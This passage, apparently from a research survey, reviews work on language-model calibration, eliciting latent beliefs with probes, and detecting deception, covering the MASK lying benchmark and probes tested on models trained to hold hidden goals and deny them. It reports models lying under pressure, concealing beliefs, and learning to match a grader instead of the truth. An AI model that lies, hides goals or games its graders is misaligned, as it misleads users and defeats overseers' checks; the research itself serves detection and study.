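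It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning and confidence afterwards are estimates of different things. If a model solves a certain problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 60% before it starts. Afterwards, it should be higher if the solution checks out and lower if the model had to guess at a step. The models made their forecasts about conjectures before the attempt, whereas most of the other results in this section concern an answer the model had already chosen.

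When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its final answer reflects only that one chain of thought, so it can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, these probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on one set of questions. Yet they ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method tested, with an AUROC of 0.72.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory is about the spread of sampled answers, so it neither predicts nor rules out the finding that reasoning models state well-calibrated confidence on LifeEval. A model can learn to state accurate confidence in some other way, such as through a reward.

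### Repairs

Damani and colleagues tried the most direct repair, which is to include confidence in the reward. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

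This works because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Log loss is also proper, but if it were the penalty, the model would score better by giving deliberately wrong answers whenever its best chance of being right was below about 65%. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with zero confidence would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it is never greater than 1.

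Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the needed paragraphs. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
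| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, which fits the argument that pretraining calibrates token probabilities but not stated ones. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. It halved the error on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining expected calibration error of 0.21 is still large.

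*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found the same pattern in three small models. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence, and rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration. Finlay and colleagues reward a model for the confidence it states before and after it reasons. They compare the first confidence with the share of attempts that succeed, and the second with the result of the attempt just made. On maths problems, this gave a 7-billion-parameter model less than half the ECE of the best single-confidence method. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

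Other repairs use the calibration that the base model already had. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the post-trained model write the answer, then feeds it to the base model and uses the average probability the base model gives the answer's tokens as the confidence. A version that uses less compute trains a small component to convert the post-trained model's activations into those of the base model. Neither version needs correct answers for training. Across five datasets, the approach reduced ECE by an average of 43% relative to the best existing methods that also work without correct answers.

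Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, instead average the two sets of weights:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × weights before + λ × weights after

Some values of λ between 0 and 1 gave models that were more accurate than both originals and recovered much of the lost calibration. The accuracy that post-training adds therefore doesn't have to come with this loss of calibration.

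The simplest fix is to adjust the temperature, a number that divides the logarithms of all the token probabilities before they are rescaled. Kadavath and colleagues found that this made their post-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests. The coin example suggests why one number can undo most of the distortion if the reward stretched all the log-odds by a similar factor. Dividing the log-odds by 5.9 moves the forecast of 0.96 back to 0.635. The reward would push a forecast of 0.8 to 0.9994, and the same division returns it to 0.78. Adjusting the temperature cannot help if post-training has changed how the model ranks the answers, and it doesn't directly correct the probabilities that a model states in its answers.

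For users who can't retrain a model or see its probabilities, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's own in a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. In their tests, this lowered the expected calibration error of stated percentages by 0.18 on average.

### What calibration leaves open

A calibrated model may still update badly. Suppose two forecasters see one flip of a coin from the drawer and forecast the next. The first ignores the flip and always gives heads 0.55. The second applies Bayes' rule and gives heads 0.66 after a head and 0.41 after a tail. Over many draws, both have an ECE of zero. The Brier score is the better measure here, but even their Brier scores differ only slightly, at 0.248 for the first and 0.232 for the second.

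A model can also score as well calibrated while misreporting its confidence on particular questions, because every measure here is an average. If a model that was perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions misstated its confidence on ten of them, its ECE would rise by at most 0.02. A tester would probably attribute an error that small to chance, even if those ten were the only questions where the model could gain from answering falsely.

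Rewards for calibration have a related weakness because they compare a model's stated confidence with a grader's verdict. If the grader makes systematic mistakes, the model learns to state the probability that the grader will accept an answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true.

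## What do these results mean for finding out what a model believes?

People who question a model usually want to know what it believes, but they get only its answers. Training can make those answers differ from its beliefs, for example by teaching it to repeat the misconceptions of the people it imitates. EleutherAI, a research group, credits Christiano and others with stating this problem in 2021 under the name Eliciting Latent Knowledge. The goal was to find a reliable way to extract information that a capable model must contain, even if the model has an incentive to conceal it.

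Economists elicit beliefs from people by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read every activation in a network and restart it from the same state as often as they like. To use these advantages, they need to know what a belief would look like inside a network.

### Criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

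| Requirement | What it demands | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | On settled questions, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | The state obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence does not change it | "Most Westerners believe this" is also roughly coherent |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works in every subject | The direction that encodes truth seems to vary between kinds of statement |
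| Use | The network relies on the state to decide what to write | Nobody knows the network's overall algorithm |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for coherence partly on practical grounds. If a probe gives "seven is larger than two" a high probability and "two is smaller than seven" a low one, nobody can say what the model believes. They had found a failure of this kind in a probe that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023. Its accuracy was above 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

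Only the coherence requirement directly requires a state's probabilities to be coherent. A state that meets the accuracy requirement gives truths high probabilities and falsehoods low ones, so it will be nearly coherent on those sentences. A state can meet the uniformity and use requirements without being coherent. For example, it could have the same form in every subject and guide everything the model writes, yet give 0.6 both to a claim and to its negation.

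None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief requires Bayesian updating. They leave open whether a model's beliefs must change in any particular way over time, and note that philosophers dispute such rules even for people. So a model that updates badly can still have beliefs by their standard. Contradictions between separate chats count more strongly against a model having beliefs, but only if they also appear in its internal state.

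### Searching for truth by its coherence

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used coherence to search for beliefs. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs yes-no questions but no answers. They write each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" no longer separate the two. They then fit a linear probe that turns the activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" version. The probe minimizes

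loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two answers of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and a confident 1 and 0 have no loss.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one label, and a probe fitted to the correct answers reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This suggests that the activations still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving.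 But the misleading prompts hardly affected most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

The method also doesn't show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored it both ways and kept the better result, though they describe how one could identify the "true" end without labels.

### Many features are coherent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. This resembles the earlier problem that every consistent forecaster is Bayesian with some prior.

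Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a linear probe on real activations would find such a property, which the proof does not show. They gave Chinchilla-70B, a base model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

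In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result has other possible explanations, because the prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, which made her opinion some evidence about the review. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" appeared twice.

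A third experiment avoids both problems. The prompt described Alice as giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer to the question being asked. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting values. On questions about companies, almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though these probes remained accurate on other topics.

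*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method for cases like these. It explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired sentences, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods will avoid distractions like "Banana" but still fail to distinguish the model's knowledge from a character's. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text on the web. Each set of beliefs is roughly coherent, so adding more rules of logic to the search would not rule them out.

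### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence across many questions instead of within each pair. Their method works on base models and uses token probabilities. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", with the highest

score = α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled questions) − contradictions

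The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much the sum counts towards the score. The penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one maths problem correct, rules out trivial solutions like labelling everything "true". The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

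With Llama 3 base models, this method worked as well as training on correct labels when the task was to judge maths solutions or answers to questions about common misconceptions. It worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels when the task was to judge which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It also reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task where models outperform people, compared with 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

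The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests why this works, since labels that all follow one hidden concept should predict each other well. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes a similar argument. It defines coherence as the joint probability a pretrained model assigns to all its answers, so the most coherent answers also have the shortest description under that model. Preferring them guards against overfitting, much as a good prior does.

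This also means that the search favours whatever concept the model's prior favours. Wen and colleagues showed this limit with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the model's prior favoured this preference, and the method did no better than chance. Someone using the method would notice this failure on a few test cases. They would find it harder to notice that the search had found "what an expert would say" instead of the truth, because the two agree on almost every question that anyone can check.

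*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested existing methods on harder data. Some datasets had a prominent feature other than truth, some had far more correct than incorrect examples, and some included questions the model could not answer. Every method did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones. Uneven data are hard to avoid in practice, because someone who doesn't know which examples are correct can't make sure that half of them are. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets using the known labels.

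### Do decisions follow stated beliefs?

Another approach is to accept the stated probability and check whether it explains what the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients from four medical settings. In one chat, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Yamin and colleagues derived two tests that apply whatever the model's preferences, including how it weighs different mistakes, and even if its choices are somewhat random.

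One test is whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. Imagine many patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease. If the ones it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the others, its decisions draw on information missing from the 30%. The researchers found such information in all 16 combinations of model and medical setting. They then measured how much it helped to predict the patient's true condition from the decision as well as the probability:

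| Model | Average reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average was not clearly different from zero. The setting mattered as much as the model, with reductions of 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever in children.

Rounding or random variation in a model's answers could produce these gaps without any concealment. For example, if a model leans towards 40% for one patient and 60% for another but gives "50%" for both, its decisions will contain information that its stated probabilities lack.

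The other test is whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The other six were compatible with a consistent shift but did not establish one. Yamin and colleagues show that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on those cases, from some nearly rational agent that really holds the stated belief. They caution that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

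They separately checked whether the models' stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability, and found that models whose decisions matched their stated beliefs were not necessarily more coherent. A stated probability can therefore be a fair guide to a model's decisions while contradicting the model's other stated probabilities.

Smolin and Wilder consider a model that gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. They found that such mismatches are much less common in the most capable models. In weaker models, answers to differently framed questions sometimes seem to reflect the same underlying quantity on different scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers. Compared directly, the numbers would seem contradictory, although either scale might predict the model's behaviour well.

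### Choices that were never made

Sometimes a model has no stable belief to elicit. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of 20 Questions in which one model secretly chooses one of ten numbers or objects and another tries to guess it. After every turn, they asked the first model which item it had chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that the question didn't appear in the game itself.

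| Model | Turns on which the number changed | Turns on which the object changed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In almost every game, the model changed its choice at least once. Luo and colleagues ran the models without reasoning at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain those models' changes. GPT-4o changed its choice often but never contradicted its earlier replies, so a player who saw only the game would not have noticed.

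The models may never have chosen a number, although Luo and colleagues describe them as losing track of a goal. Once the player has said "yes, it's even", the conversation is compatible with every even number on the list. A Bayesian text predictor would spread its probability over all of them, and a small change in the conversation could alter which was most likely. Asking "Which number did you choose?" would then make the model choose a number rather than report an earlier choice.

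Putting the chosen item in the prompt solved the problem. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to stay close to its first distribution over the candidates also reduced the changes, from 37% of turns to 14%, but the model's replies still contradicted each other in every game. We can learn little from this result about facts like the capital of France, which the model's weights supply again on every turn. It is more relevant to questions about a model's own plans, which may not exist until someone asks about them.

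Methods for measuring a model's prior can also give wrong results. One procedure repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it, on the assumption that each answer is a random draw from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* reports that models sometimes give their single best answer almost every time, even when the software samples at random. The procedure can then settle on a "false prior" that the model does not have.

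### Stability as a clue

Two measures from 2026 test for stable beliefs by altering the prompt. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B, a post-trained model, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Consistent answers to a repeated question are therefore weak evidence of a stable belief.

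Their alternative also asks about related facts. If the question is who held a certain office, the related ones might concern that person's career. The score is

score = share of right answers to the question × geometric mean of the shares for related questions

If a model always answers the main question correctly, but answers two related questions correctly every time and two others only half the time, its score for the main question is 0.71. Among questions that a model answered the same way every time, Xu and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the high-scoring questions and 28.8 points on the low-scoring ones, and three other models showed similar differences.

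Some of these changes may be reasonable, since other agents' opinions, including a user's, are evidence. The score also can't be computed when nobody knows the right answers.

Cross-contextual consistency, which Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) propose in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, doesn't need correct answers. The software adds an irrelevant sentence on a similar topic before the question. For instance, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists at a castle. It samples 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, and measures how much the distribution of answers moves. The table shows how well this ranked right answers above wrong ones, averaged over 16 models (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance):

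| Questions | Stated confidence | Agreement between repeated answers | Cross-contextual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Short factual questions | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Common sense | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The measure did better than the alternatives on all four, but only slightly better than chance on the statistics questions. A model that always repeats the same misconception would get a perfect score on this measure. But the model might believe the misconception, so a measure can fail to detect errors and still be a good guide to belief.

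### The network's belief or the persona's?

When a model playing Charles Darwin denies knowing about DNA, asking what the model believes could mean asking about the character or about the network that produces it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to separate the two with linear probes fitted to plain true and false statements. They had post-trained models play 15 historical characters and tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether.

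They compared role-play with emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on bad examples from a narrow area, here mainly bad medical advice. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Stood by a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from it in a later question |
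|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model that imitated a character's answers played the part convincingly but mostly retracted the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompting a model to play a character also changed the probe's readings little. Deeper character training teaches the model from a written description of the character's outlook and from the model's own reflections in that role. This made the model defend the false claims about as often as the misaligned model did. Yet the probe's readings moved less than half as far as they did for the misaligned model, a difference that could not have been seen from behaviour alone.

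The comparison isn't exact, because the misaligned model shifted most on claims such as denials of historical atrocities, not outdated science. Probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it. In the imitation-trained models, a claim's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21).

The role-play results fit the comparison of a base model to an author, who can write a character's mistakes without sharing them. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment instead changes part of the model's own worldview. But the probes can't show that the network has a worldview separate from every character. They were fitted to a model already trained to be an assistant, so they might be detecting the beliefs of the assistant persona. If training replaced that persona with a worse one, their readings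 would change too. Whether the network has any beliefs apart from its personas depends on how far persona selection explains what post-training does.

Role-play can have larger effects inside the network during a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed prewritten dialogues, including one in which the model talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The direction that encodes factual truth still worked for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that true answers looked false and vice versa. Testing a probe only on general facts would not have revealed this reversal.

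A belief can also be specific to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a question, copied the conversation at that point and questioned the copies separately. The reasoning had changed the model's beliefs enough that Smolin and Wilder sometimes found it useful to distinguish a conversation's beliefs from those of the underlying model.

### What an elicitor can do with partial coherence

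Anyone trying to find out what a model believes should first decide whose belief matters. If they want to predict what a customer service assistant will tell people, they should measure the assistant persona's answer in a realistic conversation, even if a probe gives a different result. Someone using a model as a source of scientific knowledge would do better to ask it outside any role and check that the answer stays the same when the persona changes.

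When a model's answers conflict, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's contradictory answers about Taiwan put the chance of a blockade or quarantine at either 35% or 12%. That range is enough for a company that would buy insurance at any risk above 10%, but not for one that would buy only above 25%. Both answers could still be wrong, and a third wording of the question could produce an answer outside the range.

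Such ranges will sometimes be narrow enough to ignore. When Andrews and Sarkar looked for bets that would guarantee a profit from contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, they found a profit of at least 1% of the stake in only six of 100 cases. So measuring the size of the contradictions is more useful than checking whether there are any.

Contradictions among a model's answers are stronger evidence that the answers are unreliable than agreement is that they are reliable, because a misconception or a character's opinion can be as consistent as the truth. For decisions that matter, an evaluator can compare the probability the model states with the choices it makes in similar cases, as Yamin and colleagues did. A probe needs to be rechecked after any further training, and it needs to be tested on the subject of the conversation as well as on general facts.

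A model's beliefs are hardest to find out on questions nobody can answer. Researchers can first test their method on questions whose answers they know but withhold from it, using prompts in which a confident expert is wrong. If the method reports the expert's opinion, it could do the same on questions nobody can answer, where nobody could catch the mistake.

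## Can inconsistent beliefs reveal deception?

Deception means asserting something one believes is false in order to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying in much the same way.

A language model can give a false answer for reasons other than deception. Suppose a bakery's AI assistant tells a customer that a cake has no nuts, but it does. If the assistant believed its answer, it made an error. If the customer had asked it to play a dishonest baker, it was role-playing. If its answer depended on how the customer worded the question, it had no stable belief to contradict. It deceived the customer only if it believed the cake contained nuts and was trying to make the customer think otherwise.

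*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds reflex to the list. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because whining has worked before, not because it has any idea what its owner will think. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. One way to distinguish the two is to change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner has probably just learned a habit.

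### The argument from cross-examination

Wu and colleagues compare using inconsistent beliefs to detect deception with cross-examination in court. An honest witness only has to describe what happened, but a liar has to keep each claim consistent with their other claims, their actions and what they say in other settings. Enough questions may therefore expose a contradiction.

A model's actions are often the most revealing evidence. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to act on the belief that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked directly, the model said it had no information about the user's gender, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form for a woman. In an ordinary chat, though, there may be no action to compare with the model's words. Smith and colleagues point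 out that it is easy to catch a model asserting two contradictory things, but harder to tell which one it believes.

Contradictions are weak evidence of deception if honest models also contradict themselves. By Bayes' rule, a contradiction multiplies the odds of deception by

P(contradiction | deceptive) / P(contradiction | honest)

The models that Filbry and colleagues tested often contradicted themselves across separate chats, though nothing in the questions gave them a reason to lie. If honest models contradict themselves half the time, a contradiction can at most double the odds that a model is deceptive, even if deceptive models always contradict themselves. Large contradictions are rarer and so could be stronger evidence.

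A capable deceiver can also give consistent answers. Smith and colleagues note that asking a question in several wordings is often enough to learn what a model believes, but a model sustaining a lie will repeat it each time. A contradiction could even be evidence of honesty. If deceptive models prepare their answers and contradict themselves 25% of the time, while honest models work out each answer afresh and contradict themselves 50% of the time, finding a contradiction halves the odds that a model is deceptive.

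### Establishing the belief first

A better method is to find out what a model believes when it has no reason to lie, then look for statements that contradict that belief. Ren and colleagues do this with MASK, a benchmark of 1,500 human-written scenarios. In an example reprinted in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the model acts as a customer service representative for Apple and is told to maintain the company's positive image. A customer demands a yes-or-no answer on whether third-party investigations linked Apple to forced labour.

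The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral setting. For yes-no facts, they add two related questions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief about the fact, and nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie. Otherwise, a second language model extracts the claim from each answer and a program compares them. A model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure counts as honest. Some scenarios state the relevant facts in the prompt, so the researchers don't test belief separately.

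Among ten leading post-trained and reasoning models, the share of scenarios in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more often (the correlation with honesty was −0.60). The automatic labels for lies are imperfect, and Ren and colleagues agreed with them 86.4% of the time when they labelled 150 examples by hand. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

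Later scores are much higher. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished scenarios, the best models avoid lying about 96% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without reasoning and 82% with it. But the score counts every response that isn't a lie, including evasions and cases where the model has no stable belief. These make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, and a model with no stable beliefs could score 100% on questions that test for them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) therefore also uses a normalized score, which covers only cases where the testers could identify what the model knows. If a model lies in 20% of scenarios and has no clear belief in 40%, its ordinary score is 80%. But it lies in a third of the cases where it has a belief, so its normalized score is 67%. The belief check could also explain part of the link between computing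 power and lying, because larger models passed it more often and so had more opportunities to lie.

How a test treats role-play matters even more. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze in its answer, as if writing fiction. MASK would count the answer as a lie, but the model may not have meant to mislead anyone. When asked, the larger models called most MASK prompts implausible as real instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Models that recognize a test may also answer differently than they would in ordinary use.

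xAI now uses a version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90% for Grok 4.6. These figures can't be compared with Grok 2's 63.0%, because both the model and the grading have changed. The new grading also requires judging whether a model was knowingly playing a part, the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe.

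MASK measures how readily a model lies, which may have little to do with how well it deceives. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models that process images and text played a game in which an impostor must avoid detection. Their MASK scores did not significantly predict how often they won as the impostor, though with only 12 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Looking for lies in the activations

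A model's activations might reveal a lie that isn't evident from its output. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding an "honesty" vector to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a post-trained model, raised its MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. So something in the activations affects honesty, at least as MASK measures it.

Researchers usually build a deception detector by fitting a linear probe to activations from honest and dishonest answers, often ones the model was instructed to give. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the cutoff. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

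Researchers need examples that are known to be deceptive before they can trust a figure like this. Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't yet enough of them, and give several cases where an obvious label could be wrong. Gemma 3 27B chose a wrong answer for a user who claimed to be building a bioweapon, then told the user that it was deliberately disrupting the plan. When Gemini was told that it was the Chinese model Qwen, it maintained this so firmly that the prompt seemed to have changed its belief about itself. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. The probe results of Sturgeon and colleagues also suggest that a detector that compares a model's internal representation of truth with its words could mistake role-play for lying.

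Researchers could use the model's written reasoning to label its answers as honest or deceptive, but that would test only for deception the model spells out. Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't guarantee real examples of deception, because the model may learn to make false statements without believing they are false.

Cooney and colleagues tried to meet this objection with 13 reasoning models, trained from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Each has a hidden belief or habit that it mentions in its reasoning but denies in its answer. The researchers discarded responses without a clear sign of the belief in the reasoning, and tested some of the models on new kinds of task. Those that had learned the user's gender from the newer Qwen acted on it in 78% of the new cases. The table compares detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. Balanced accuracy is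 the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe of the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

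The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Much of its steep drop in accuracy therefore came from a cutoff that didn't suit the new models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they can already detect another way. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims like "this model has no hidden goal, with 95% confidence", though a detector might still be useful alongside other checks.

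Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, are more optimistic. They set aside intent and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They infer the belief from clear evidence in the conversation, from the model's answers when it is not under pressure, or from training that requires the model to have learned the fact. They train their probes mainly on 163,016 transcripts in which a reader can identify the falsehood from the text, and the best probes combine activations from many layers and tokens.

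They then tested the probes on lies that a reader couldn't identify, because the same denial could be true from one model and false from another. Eight models trained from Qwen3.6-27B, seven of them built by Cooney and colleagues, denied having various hidden goals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, just above 0.8 for two and 0.63 for the last. More varied training data and more flexible probes therefore seem to recover much of the signal that the earlier detectors missed. However, this test also included only lies that a monitor had recognized in the written reasoning. A much simpler measure did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The model is asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and the measure compares the token probabilities of admitting and denying a lie.

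In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an answer key that pointed to a different answer. An answer key is good evidence, so a model that switches may have honestly changed its mind. They largely avoided this problem by instead testing the claim that the model would have given the same answer without the key. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe and the simpler measure both identified false claims almost perfectly.

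A hidden goal may also belong to only one persona. One of the eight models recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to users on the free tier, and it tells both groups that it has no such goal. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of its denials to free users, using a cutoff that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questioned only that persona could get an honest denial from a model that misleads other people.

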